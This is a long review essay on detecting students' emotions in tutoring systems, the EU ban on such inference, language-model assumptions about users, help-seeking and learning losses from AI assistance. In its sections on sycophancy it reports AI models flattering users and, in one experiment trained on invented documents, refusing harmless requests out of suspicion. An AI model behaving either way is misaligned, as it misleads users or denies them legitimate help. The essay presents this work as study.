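The observers' kappa was 0.63. If chance alone would have produced 40 per cent agreement, they agreed on about 78 per cent of the moments. A detector trained on such labels learns to predict what an observer would write down, which only approximates what the student feels.

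Students can also label their own feelings. Twenty-eight American undergraduates used AutoTutor, a program that teaches through typed conversation. They then watched videos of their faces and screens and, at twenty-second intervals, named what they had been feeling.

The next step is to find signals that correlate with the labels. In *Confusion*, D'Mello and Graesser (2014) describe many from their work on AutoTutor. Confused students tended to lower their brows and tighten their eyelids. They put less pressure on the backrest of a pressure-sensitive chair, which suggests that they were sitting upright. Their answers were slower and shorter, used fewer connecting words such as "because", and often came after a vague hint or negative feedback. They almost never told the tutor that they were confused, and "I'm confused" appeared only once in 1,167 typed responses.

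Researchers then train a program called a classifier to predict the labels from combinations of signals. They test it on students who were not in the training data, in case it has learned the habits of particular people, such as one student's frown of concentration.

Cameras and special chairs are hard to provide for a whole school, so many detectors use only the tutor's logs. These record how long a student took on each step, how many hints she asked for and how many errors she made in a row. A long pause followed by four quick wrong answers might suggest that she got stuck and started guessing.

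### Accuracy in ordinary classrooms

In 2015 Nigel Bosch and colleagues tested camera-based detectors in a school computer lab, where students fidgeted and talked to each other. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the detectors scored 0.87 for delight, which is easy to see, but only 0.65 for confusion, 0.63 for frustration and 0.61 for boredom. In 2013 Zachary Pardos, Baker and colleagues had built detectors for ASSISTments that used logs instead of a camera. These did about as well, scoring 0.63 for boredom and 0.74 for confusion.

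Such scores can be useful for research on thousands of students, but they are a weak basis for interrupting one of them. Baker and colleagues observed boredom only about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a detector catches half of all moments of boredom and wrongly flags 30 per cent of other moments, which is roughly what a score of 0.64 allows. In 1,000 moments, it would catch 25 of the 50 when the student is bored and wrongly flag 285 others, so only about one alarm in twelve would be right. A designer can set the detector to flag fewer moments, but it will then miss more boredom.

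Detectors also tend to do worse with new groups of students. In 2014 Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues trained detectors on urban, suburban or rural students who all used the same software, ASSISTments, in the north-eastern United States. Detectors trained mainly on one group still did not generalise to the others. Larger cultural differences could make this worse. The Filipino students showed their feelings openly, and Baker and colleagues warn that observers elsewhere may need to look for different signs.

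### Boredom, frustration and confusion

Designers who respond to feelings have often started with frustration, because it looks like the most urgent problem. Baker and colleagues' results suggest that boredom deserves more attention. Besides AutoTutor, they studied 36 students playing The Incredible Machine, a puzzle game, and 140 using Aplusix, an algebra tutor. To measure whether a state persists, they compared how often it followed itself with how common it was overall:

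L = [P(next | previous) − P(next)] / [1 − P(next)]

An L of 0 means that a student in a given state is no more likely than usual to be in it at the next observation. In Aplusix, L was 0.21 for boredom and 0.07 for frustration. If each state occurs 5 per cent of the time, a bored student has about a 25 per cent chance of being bored three minutes later, and a frustrated student about a 12 per cent chance of being frustrated. Boredom was the most persistent state in all three programs.

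Bored students using Aplusix were also more likely than usual to be gaming the system at the next observation. None of the 39 students who became frustrated were gaming it then.

Baker and colleagues call the evidence linking boredom to gaming the system strong, but the link was statistically significant in only one of the two programs where they could test it. In the puzzle game, only eight students were ever bored. Sessions lasted 45 minutes at most, so the study can't show how daily frustration affects a student over a month. Still, the study gives designers a reason not to respond urgently to every sign of frustration.

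Confusion may even be useful. *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), by D'Mello, Lehman, Pekrun and Graesser, describes two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, in which the software deliberately confused people. The learners discussed flawed scientific studies with two animated characters, an expert tutor and a fellow student. In some conversations the characters contradicted each other, and at least one was wrong. The learner had to decide who was right, and the software corrected the false information before the conversation ended.

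When the contradictions confused people, they later did substantially better on tests of those topics than on tests of topics taught without contradictions. They could also find flaws in studies quite unlike the ones they had discussed. Contradictions that didn't confuse them made no difference. D'Mello and Graesser think learners benefit from working to resolve confusion rather than from being confused. In another of their experiments, people who partly worked out why a device had broken understood it better afterwards than people who stayed confused.

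The researchers randomised the contradictions but could not randomise who became confused. People who noticed a contradiction may have been paying closer attention, which could account for some of their better results. D'Mello and Graesser also advise against deliberately confusing learners who are struggling, poorly motivated or at risk of dropping out. Before deciding to leave a student confused, a tutor would therefore need to detect her confusion and also estimate whether she can resolve it herself, which depends on what she knows.

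### Choosing a response

Even a tutor that detected feelings perfectly would still have to decide how to respond. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues of tutors that respond to feelings, uses boredom as an example. A student may be bored because the work is too easy, because it is too hard, or because she sees no point in it. Harder problems would help in the first case and make things worse in the second. Explaining why the subject matters can also backfire. In an experiment the review cites, telling less competent students how maths was relevant to their lives made them value it less, apparently because they found the message threatening.

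The affect-sensitive version of AutoTutor is one of the best-known attempts to respond to learners' feelings. It used the student's facial expressions, posture and conversation so far to detect boredom, confusion and frustration, then offered encouragement with a suitable tone of voice and expression on its animated face. It might tell a mildly bored student that "this stuff can be kind of dull sometimes" and that it would help her get through it. It would tell a confused student that the material was at fault and urge her to keep going.

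The researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to this version or the ordinary one for two half-hour sessions. Emotional support helped students who began with little knowledge of the subject, but only in the second session. For students who began with more, the supportive tutor was less effective than the ordinary one in the first session. Perhaps students who were doing well didn't need reassurance and found it disruptive, while beginners needed time to get used to it. But these are differences between subgroups in particular sessions of a small experiment, so they need replication.

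The experiment also can't show how much the detector contributed. Its comparison group got no emotional support at all, so beginners might have benefited just as much from kind remarks at random moments. An experiment with ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor, made that kind of comparison. Its 72 learners got extra explanations when they sounded uncertain about a correct answer, at random moments, or not at all. The first group learned slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because detection errors made the tutor miss many chances to respond.

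Another system, GazeTutor, tracked learners' eyes, told them to pay attention when they looked away, and repeated what they seemed to have missed. Across 48 learners, it improved answers to questions that required deeper reasoning. Learners with high scholastic aptitude gained the most, while those with low aptitude did somewhat worse than without it, which is nearly the opposite of AutoTutor's pattern. Some of the low-aptitude learners may have looked away because they couldn't follow the explanation, in which case hearing it again would not have helped.

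D'Mello and colleagues conclude that using the same strategy for everyone has reached its limits. That seems right, but to adapt its strategy to each student, the tutor would have to infer why she is bored as well as whether she is, and it is already unreliable at detecting boredom.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions in schools

In the European Union, schools may no longer use many of these detectors. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. The Act's preamble cites as reasons for the ban the systems' limited reliability, their failure to generalise across cultures and situations, and the imbalance of power between institutions and the people in them.

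The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice, posture or the rhythm of someone's typing. An AutoTutor with a camera would therefore be illegal in a European classroom. The ban does not cover software that infers emotions from the content of what a student writes, and it probably does not cover detectors that use only her answers and hint requests. Under the guidelines, an adult may choose a language-learning app that reads emotions from her voice, but a school may not require its students to use it.

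The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, and the distinction between biometric data and text comes from elsewhere in the Act. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's courts could read the ban more broadly. Psychologists also disagree about whether confusion counts as an emotion, as D'Mello and Graesser recount, although the guidelines favour a broad understanding of "emotion".

If the Commission's reading holds, the law restricts a camera that detects a frown but not a chat tutor that infers from a student's messages that she is close to tears. Inferring distress from text could be just as intrusive, and language models do it easily.

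### What language models assume people want

A message such as "did I mess up?" may be a request for comfort or for an honest assessment. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that sycophantic replies result from misreading such messages. They use "assumptions" as shorthand for what a model's text and internal numbers indicate about the user, without claiming that the model has beliefs.

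They ask a model to read a message and infer the writer's state of mind. In the open-ended version, the model gives the three most likely accounts of what the writer is thinking and seeking, with a probability for each. In the structured version, it scores the writer from 0 to 1 on nine scales, such as how much the person is seeking validation, emotional support or information, and how likely the person is to be right.

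The researchers applied this to requests for personal advice, descriptions of conflicts, and Reddit posts by people who had behaved badly and asked whether they were in the wrong. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions, appearing in 12 to 16 per cent of responses on average. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28 per cent of GPT-4o's responses and 27 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In ordinary conversations with chatbots, the most common phrases were about creative writing.

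These descriptions match human judgements only moderately well. When three people rated 90 messages on the same nine scales, the largest models scored about 0.72 for agreement with them, where guessing would score 0.5. Affect detectors in classrooms score close to that, although the messages here were chosen partly because they are easy to misread.

A model's description of the user could be a story that has nothing to do with how it answers. To test this, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the scores from the internal numbers of two Llama models. Each probe learns a direction, v, along which those numbers change as the score rises. The researchers then pushed the numbers along that direction while the model wrote its reply:

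steered h = h + α × v

Here h is the model's original list of internal numbers, and α sets the strength of the push, from −4 to 4. A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it.

Strengthening the model's assumption that someone wanted emotional support or validation generally made its replies more validating and more evasive. Strengthening the assumption that the person wanted information made them less validating. This steering reduced the general quality of replies by about 10 per cent at most on an automatic measure, whereas steering with probes trained directly on sycophancy reduced it by more than half in the worst case.

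Strengthening the assumption that a person wanted objectivity unexpectedly made replies hedge more, perhaps because the models treated objectivity as having no opinion. Steering also had little effect on whether models accepted users' flawed premises, and only weakly affected factual errors. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting features of language that accompany an assumption rather than the assumption itself. The experiments are therefore good evidence that these internal directions affect how much a model flatters people, but weaker evidence about what the directions represent.

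Asking a model for its assumptions about a user can also change its replies. When models scored the user before replying, their replies could become more sycophantic. A developer who added this step so that users could inspect the model's assumptions might therefore increase sycophancy.

### Different expectations of people and machines

Cheng and colleagues think that models predict people want reassurance because the models were trained on conversations between humans. If so, that prediction might be reasonable when people talk to a friend but wrong when they talk to a machine. To test this, the researchers had two groups of online workers judge the same questions. One group imagined asking an AI system the question and said what kind of support they would mainly expect. The other group said what kind of support the person asking was mainly seeking from another human.

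For 48 questions written to hint at a wish for validation, 94 per cent of answers in the human version were for reassurance or comfort rather than information, compared with 58 per cent in the AI version. For 50 of the Reddit posts, the figures were 68 and 54 per cent. People seem to want objective answers from AI more often than from each other.

But most answers in the AI version still chose reassurance or comfort, so a model that always gave blunt assessments would misread many people too. The two versions also differed in the question as well as the listener, because one group reported what they would expect and the other judged what a stranger was seeking. In a further test with more similar wording, each text was described either as a message or as a message to an AI, and readers again inferred a stronger wish for information and practical help when the message was for an AI. None of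 these people were asking about their own lives, though, and Cheng and colleagues note that stated expectations may differ from actual preferences.

The study also did not test where the models' assumptions come from. Human conversation is a plausible source, but training on users' ratings could also teach a model that people want reassurance.

### Whether models agree about the same person

If a model's impression of a user is a measurement, repeating it should give the same result. Krzemińska and colleagues had three models rate segments of recorded call-centre conversations on 213 measures, including emotion, engagement and intention. Each model rated every segment four times.

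Only 31 of the 213 measures (15 per cent) were highly repeatable in all three models. Simple counts and lengths were generally stable. Interpretations of people's states were less so, and measures of emotion were among the least repeatable in the two Gemini models. A system that acted on a single reading could treat a caller as upset when a second reading of the same recording would have rated her as calm.

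Only nine of the 31 repeatable measures produced nearly identical values in every pair of models. Averaging four ratings raised the number of repeatable measures to 89, but only 19 of those agreed closely across all three models. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore see measured customer frustration rise even if its customers felt the same as before.

The models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are now old, and the newer Gemini model was more consistent than the older one on most kinds of measure. But better consistency would not show that a rating was correct, because several models can make the same mistake about a person, as may happen when they all assume that she wants validation.

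### When the guess is wrong

A system that misjudges a user's motives can be too suspicious as well as too kind. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. The documents described the same tasks but gave users different motives. In one set, a researcher reviewed the literature to make findings accessible to the public, and in another, the researcher did it to mislead funders.

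The copy trained on descriptions of exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, while the other copies did so for at most 2 per cent. It also gave less help with harmless requests than the original model and more help with malicious ones, so its suspicion hurt honest users without protecting anybody. Those users had done nothing to justify the suspicion, which the model had learned from descriptions of other people.

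The experiment was deliberately extreme, and ordinary models don't read that much malice into requests. But the suspicious copy was also the least sycophantic of all the models on each of the three measures, so a developer who checked only for sycophancy would have preferred it. A system can be less sycophantic without understanding what people want.

Misplaced kindness is easier to miss because the person may be grateful for it. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on questions from patients and relatives that contained false beliefs about cancer. "Emotional support" and "seeking reassurance" were among the most common phrases in the models' descriptions of these people. Many of them probably did want support. But a reply that comforts a woman about her husband's treatment without correcting her false belief could affect what the couple decide next.

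The harm from misjudging what a student wants depends on what she could have done with a more accurate answer. Suppose she shows an assistant her essay the night before it is due and asks, "Is this terrible?" If she wants to know what to fix and gets only reassurance, she loses her last chance to improve it. If she wants reassurance and gets a list of problems, she has an unpleasant evening. If the first mistake is about three times as bad as the second, reassurance alone is the better choice only if the chance that it is all she wants is above 75 per cent. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, fewer than 60 per cent of answers favoured reassurance or comfort from an AI, even for questions that hinted at a wish for it.

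The assistant can offer both comfort and criticism by telling the student what works in her essay and what to fix, in a tone that suits someone who is nervous. It can also ask which she would prefer. Asking takes one message and gives her a say, although students who rarely admit to being confused may not admit to wanting comfort either. After she has handed the essay in, a list of its faults is no use to her that night, and reassurance does little harm even if the assistant wrongly guessed that she wanted it.

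## Do learners ask for help when it is good for them?

When a tutoring system can't detect whether a student is stuck or about to work something out, it can give her a hint button and let her decide when to use it. This works only if she presses it at the right moments. She might never press it and spend an evening on a problem that one hint would have helped her solve, or she might press it before trying anything and copy down an answer she could have found herself.

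### Avoiding hints and clicking through them

In 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger reported that students using tutoring systems often didn't ask for a hint even after several errors. When students did ask, many skipped the early hints to reach the last one, which gives the answer. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, reports that in a 2006 study by Aleven and others, 30 per cent of students' actions were hint requests made too quickly for the student to have read the previous hint.

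Estimates of how often students misuse help vary widely. Razzaq and Heffernan (2010), in *Hints*, cite a 2004 study by Aleven's group in which unproductive help-seeking made up 72 per cent of all observed actions. In a later classroom study, the same group classified only 17 per cent of actions as errors in seeking help. The gap probably has more to do with how the studies defined misuse than with how the students behaved. If students are supposed to ask for a hint after two errors, for example, a student who tries a third time breaks the rule even if she succeeds. Still, students in the later study who made more help-seeking errors tended to improve less at geometry (a correlation of −0.42).

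Some students avoid hints because of their beliefs about asking for help. Roll and colleagues' examples include the beliefs that only weak people ask for help, that an error is better than a hint, and that hints always lower a student's skill level. The last belief has some basis, since tutors may give less credit for steps completed with a hint.

Students can game the system by clicking through hints to the answer, or by entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the software accepts a number. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a short unit on scatterplots, for twenty seconds at a time. Gaming took up only 3 per cent of the time, but 24 per cent of the students did it at least once. That share ranged from 10 to 40 per cent across the tutoring systems studied by 2008, according to *Why Students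 Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*.

The students spent much more time chatting about other things (11 per cent) than gaming, but gaming was the only off-task behaviour significantly linked to lower scores on the final test. The eight students who gamed most averaged 44 per cent, while those the observers never saw gaming averaged 78 per cent. Much of that gap existed beforehand, because the eight had averaged only 8 per cent on the first test. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with 24 students who had started equally low but never gamed. Those students averaged 68 per cent, which is still 24 points higher, though with so few students the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

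It is also unclear why these students gamed. Baker and colleagues suspected that the students had lost faith in their ability to learn the material, or cared more about finishing than understanding, rather than being bored by the subject. Students who gamed more also talked more to the teacher and classmates about the work. Perhaps they wanted help and the hints didn't give them the kind they needed.

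Adults who can ask for help freely don't always ask when it is useful either. Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 online chess players who could have an AI analyse their past games (*Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*). The players were far more likely to request this after doing well than after doing badly. Yet Riedl and Bogert estimated that feedback on successes lowered players' later performance, while feedback on failures raised it. Cost can't explain the pattern, because the website offers the analysis free, according to a later version of the study (*Who Benefits from AI?*, 2024). Players may have found it more pleasant to look at their wins.

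### Teaching students to ask

If students ask for help badly because they don't know how to ask well, a tutor could teach them. Ido Roll, Aleven and others built the Help Tutor to do this and added it to the Carnegie Mellon geometry tutor. It compared each student action with a model of sensible help-seeking. When an action departed from the model, it recommended a different one, such as reading the current hint before asking for another. The researchers left the choice to the student because they thought that blocking bad requests might improve her work that day but would not make her better at learning without the program.

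Two classroom studies tested the Help Tutor in 2005 and 2006, with 60 and 84 students. The second study added a lesson on when to ask for help and practice in judging one's own knowledge. Students' use of hints improved. In the month after the second study, when everyone was using the ordinary tutor again, students who had received the training spent about 12 seconds on a hint before requesting the next one, while the others spent about 8. But students who used the Help Tutor learned no more geometry than the others in either study.

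This casts doubt on the idea that bad help-seeking causes poor learning. Roll and colleagues suggest the cause may run the other way. A student who doesn't care about geometry will click through hints and also learn little, and slowing her clicks won't make her care. She may spend longer on a hint without thinking harder.

An earlier experiment with the same geometry tutor supports that last possibility. In *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues describe a version that made students name the theorem behind every step. These students became better at justifying their answers and at spotting problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. They were just as good at ordinary problems, although they had practised only half as many. Requiring students to explain their steps seems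 to have made them process the material in a way that teaching them to read hints slowly did not.

*When Students Should Seek Help* suggests that efforts like the Help Tutor failed to raise learning because research had not established when students need help. In a 2007 passage quoted in LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle*, Roll and others suggested that students may already know how to use hints well but prefer a correct answer now to a benefit later, much like the tempted researcher in Fudenberg and Levine's model. If so, they don't need lessons in asking for help. In *Help Helps, but only so Much* (2016), Aleven, Roll and colleagues still recommended that tutors offer hints on request, but considered such hints less important than they once had.

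Training people to ask for help well may work better with AI assistants than with tutoring systems. In a small study of a system that guides people in asking an AI for help while they solve problems, *HelpCoach* (2026) found that users' knowledge retention improved by 1.9 points, compared with 0.3 for a baseline group. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would just have pasted in all the code and pasted back the response. Improving how people ask may matter more with a general assistant because it may give the whole solution at once, while a tutor that releases its hints in stages limits the damage from a bad request.

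### An agent that reacted to gaming

In 2006, Baker and others tested Scooter, an animated dog that looked displeased when a student gamed the system and gave the student extra exercises on the skipped material. Students with Scooter gamed less, and those who got many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming students usually did. Unlike the Help Tutor, Scooter made students go back to the work they had avoided, which may be why it did more for their learning.

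That kind of correction can be unwelcome. In *Gaming the System*, Baker later described such interventions, including Scooter and the Help Tutor, as "active and often disruptive". His group turned to redesigning lessons to remove the features that seemed to encourage gaming. He also recounts that when a teacher tells a student to stop gaming, the student usually starts again as soon as the teacher walks away. When a colleague gave the same instruction in her laboratory, students obeyed. A correction that works under supervision may therefore do little for a student at home, who can also close the program if she dislikes being corrected.

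### Hints on request and hints after every error

Software wouldn't necessarily choose better moments for help than students with bad habits do. Razzaq and Heffernan compared hints on request with automatic hints among 72 eighth-grade students using ASSISTments. Each student worked on one algebra topic where hints appeared only when she clicked for them and another where a hint appeared whenever she made an error. The researchers randomised which topic came with which kind of hint, and gave a short test without feedback before and after each topic.

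Among the 61 students who completed both topics, scores rose by 14 percentage points with hints on request and by 4 with automatic hints, an effect of 0.35 standard deviations. Each test had only four questions, so the difference amounts to less than half a question, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the measured one. The experiment took place within one class period. The students had also used hints on request all year, and the automatic ones may have confused them.

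The students who asked for the most hints gained most from being able to choose when to see them, but the choice made no significant difference for those who asked for few. This is surprising if frequent requests are a sign of abuse. Razzaq and Heffernan suggest that the frequent askers may have known when a hint would be useful, while some of the others avoided hints they needed and so benefited when the software supplied them.

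Giving a hint after every error is a crude form of system-regulated help, because it treats a mistyped digit like a misunderstanding. Later researchers tried to predict when students need help. *Extending the Hint Factory for the Assistance Dilemma* describes a logic tutor that uses earlier students' work to estimate, before each step of a proof, whether the current student is likely to be unproductive, and offers a hint only if so. Students who got these hints were more likely to get help when they probably needed it. On the test afterwards, they wrote shorter proofs in less time than a control group.

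The two experiments together suggest that software can improve on students' own timing, but only if it can tell, at least roughly, who needs help. The benefit may also depend on the student. In a five-week physics experiment with 121 students, *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) found that compulsory AI hints raised low achievers' scores by 0.67 standard deviations. High achievers who had to use the system did not gain significantly and became worse at regulating their own learning. Current language models seem to help too much. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) found this when it had them follow a learner's reasoning and decide when to intervene.

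### Twelve weeks of chess

The chess trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani (2025) is the best evidence that learners with a help button use it too much. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year. They practised at home for 12 weeks and could earn bonuses of up to $150, so they had several reasons to take the trial seriously.

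Every student played against a chess program set to their own level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' page about the software, shows how the tips worked. At a critical point in the game, an alert told the student that there was a best move to find, but not what it was. After she moved, the software either confirmed that she had found it or showed her what she had missed and why it mattered. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move at any time.

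Students with the button gained less than half as much as the others (30 per cent against 64), and the gap remained when the researchers retested them some weeks after the training. Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and about 11 times by the twelfth. They knew this was bad for them. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one student told the researchers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

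The button also made students practise less. Those who had it played 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that using it reduced their sense of accomplishment. If learning rises in proportion to games played, the drop in practice alone would have cut a gain of 64 per cent to about 49 per cent, which accounts for nearly half of the gap. A supporter of the third view could reasonably cite the result as evidence for enjoyment as well as for restriction.

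The losses came from requests about positions that were challenging but within the student's ability. Requests about trivial positions, or ones far beyond the student's ability, made little difference. Students chose when to press the button, so the timing wasn't random and this part of the evidence is weaker than the main result. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost less from having the button, but still lost some. Stronger players were no better protected than beginners.

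Both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part. This suggests that even students with the button learned something from the platform, although those who took part may have been keener to begin with.

Both groups in the trial got the same alerts at the same kinds of moments. The button added a different kind of help, the solution itself, which the software never gave anyone before they had moved. The trial therefore didn't isolate the effect of who chooses when help comes. Its result is strong evidence against giving learners an answer button, but it doesn't show that students would overuse a button that only gave alerts, or that software would have chosen better moments to reveal a move.

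### Twenty-five minutes of economics

The Berlin trial by Fischer and colleagues compared immediate with delayed access to an AI tutor. The researchers had predicted that the students who had to wait would do better, but they found the opposite.

The students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an introductory economics textbook, and those in the delayed group could not use the tutor for the first ten. They all then took an unassisted multiple-choice test and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than the textbook-only group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

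The two groups with the tutor differed by 0.21 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.066. If the delay made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen. Fischer and colleagues call the result "marginally significant" in their results section but drop the qualification in their summary. The result misses the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the trial is better evidence that waiting didn't help than that it hurt.

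Students with free access to the tutor read for nearly six minutes on average before asking anything, and asked more questions as the session went on. The group that had to wait asked many questions as soon as the tutor became available, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think this group's questions had built up during the required reading, whereas students with free access could clear up each confusion as it arose.

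The Berlin students' opinions about using the AI tutor were less sensible than their behaviour, which worked even though they believed they should have waited longer. When the researchers asked how long someone should read before turning to the tutor, students who had used it said about 15 and a half minutes on average, and those who had not said 17. The students who did best had waited less than six minutes. In the chess trial, by contrast, students knew what was good for them but did something else.

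### What could reconcile the two trials

| | Chess | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 216 chess-club members | 334 university students |
| Length | 12 weeks at home | One session in a laboratory |
| Help on request | The best move | Answers to questions about a text |
| Comparison | Alerts but no answer button | The same tutor after ten minutes |
| Result | 30% gain with the button, 64% without | Free access ahead by 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.066) |

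The studies differ most obviously in length. The chess students started with some restraint and lost it over weeks, which nobody could have observed in 25 minutes. Students in Berlin also asked more questions over time, and Fischer and colleagues took this as a sign that the students were using the tutor well. If the same students had used it for a term, asking might have become a habit. Razzaq and Heffernan's experiment, which also favoured letting students request help, lasted only one class period. Other evidence suggests that some harms appear slowly. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that the full effect of AI use on entrance exam results took about two years to emerge.

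The kind of help probably matters at least as much. When the button reveals the best move, the chess student has nothing left to work out. A student who asks what a paragraph about economics means still has to understand the explanation and remember it for a test whose questions she hasn't seen. Work by Liu and others, reviewed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), fits this explanation. The harm from AI help was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. But people chose what to ask for, so those who asked for solutions may already have been less motivated.

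The help a learner needs also depends on the task. Chess players improve by making decisions and finding out which were wrong, and a player who is shown the move doesn't make the decision. Someone reading about an unfamiliar subject needs information before she can practise, so an explanation may help her as a worked example helps a beginner in algebra. Consistent with this, students in Berlin who scored lower on an initial test seemed to gain more from the tutor.

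Self-regulation, the ability to direct one's own effort, could explain part of the difference. In Berlin, the tutor raised scores by 0.35 standard deviations among students who said they seldom put off work, and by 0.50 among those who minded boredom less. It did not clearly help the others. Fischer and colleagues call these comparisons "merely suggestive" because the subgroups were small. But self-regulation can't explain the whole difference, because even the most motivated chess students did worse with the button than without it.

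The restrictions were different too. In Berlin, the software blocked all help for ten minutes, whether or not a student was confused. In the chess trial, students without the button still got alerts at moments the software had identified as important. Knowledge at Wharton recommends something in between, such as a 30-second wait before each hint or a limit on the number of hints. Small obstacles do affect how much people ask. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people used an AI assistant more when requests were cheaper. A 30-second wait would still let a confused student get an answer before she lost track of the problem, which the ten-minute wait in Berlin did not.

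The most plausible reading is that giving learners answers on request harms their learning and the harm grows over time, while giving them explanations on request is fairly safe, at least for an hour. This is still a guess, because neither trial varied the kind of help separately from who controlled it.

### The comparison that would decide it

A better trial would have four groups of chess students. Two groups would get only alerts, and two would get the best move. Within each pair, students in one group would press a button for help, and the software would decide when to help students in the other.

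The groups would have to get the same amount of help, or one might do better just because it got less. The researchers could pair each student who had a button with one who did not, and give the second student as many tips as the first had requested, at moments the software chose. Training would need to last at least as long as the original 12 weeks, since the chess students' requests kept rising, and the final test should come some weeks later and allow no help. Each group would need about 355 students for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.21 standard deviations, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjust for earlier scores. The two groups with the tutor in Berlin had 102 and 120 students.

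If students who requested alerts learned as much as those whose alerts the software timed, and both groups that saw the best move learned less, the problem would be revealing answers. Designers could then let learners decide when to ask for help, as long as the help didn't solve the problem for them. If instead both groups that requested help learned less, students would be choosing worse moments than the software even when the help was only an alert, and the case for system-regulated help would be much stronger than it is now. Repeating the trial with textbook material instead of chess would show whether the answer depends on the subject.

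## Does assistance leave people less able to work alone?

A student who does badly in an exam after a term with an AI tutor may have learned less from her practice than she would have working alone. She may have learned just as much but become quicker to give up when she has nobody to ask. Or she may have used the tutor in place of other study, such as reading or taking questions to her teacher. Her mark doesn't show which of these happened, and they need different remedies. Giving hints instead of answers might make her practice more useful, but it won't get her to do reading she has stopped doing.

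Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing people who had AI with people who did not. When those who had AI do worse, they have usually still learned something, so the harm is mostly that they learned less than they would have without it. There is less evidence that people lose skills they already had.

### Less learned from practice

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) reports the best-known experiment, in which Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students learning mathematics at a Turkish high school. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without notes or AI. During practice, some classes had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some had a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and the rest had only their notes and textbooks.

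The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the version with hints raised them by 127 per cent. In the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts this loss at 0.19 standard deviations. Students who had practised with hints did about as well as those without AI, so the hints prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice did not carry over to the exam.

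Students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the hint version thought they had done better in the exam, although they hadn't.

The chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how much they revealed. The plain one got only about half of the problems right, while the researchers had given the other the correct solutions. Some students who used the plain one may therefore have done badly because they had learned a wrong method. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which removes that source of harm but makes their answers more tempting to copy.

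Going through a mistake step by step may teach students more than seeing the right answer. FutureEd reports that the AI tutor walked students through each error in the experiment with more than 6,000 middle schoolers that found a small gain. Students without the tutor could look at a worked example, but could also skim it and move on.

Assistance can also reduce how much adults learn at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without help, those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The sample was small, and other workplace studies have had different results. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers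 knew enough to see what made a draft good.

### Giving up sooner

An ordinary exam doesn't distinguish a student who can't solve a problem from one who won't try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used a skip button to measure how often people gave up. Its three experiments included 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online.

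In the first experiment, people worked through twelve fraction problems, beginning with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some of them, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everybody did three more problems alone. People who had been given the assistant solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

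Much of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded people. They wanted to leave out anyone who couldn't do fractions, so they removed people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But somebody with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it.

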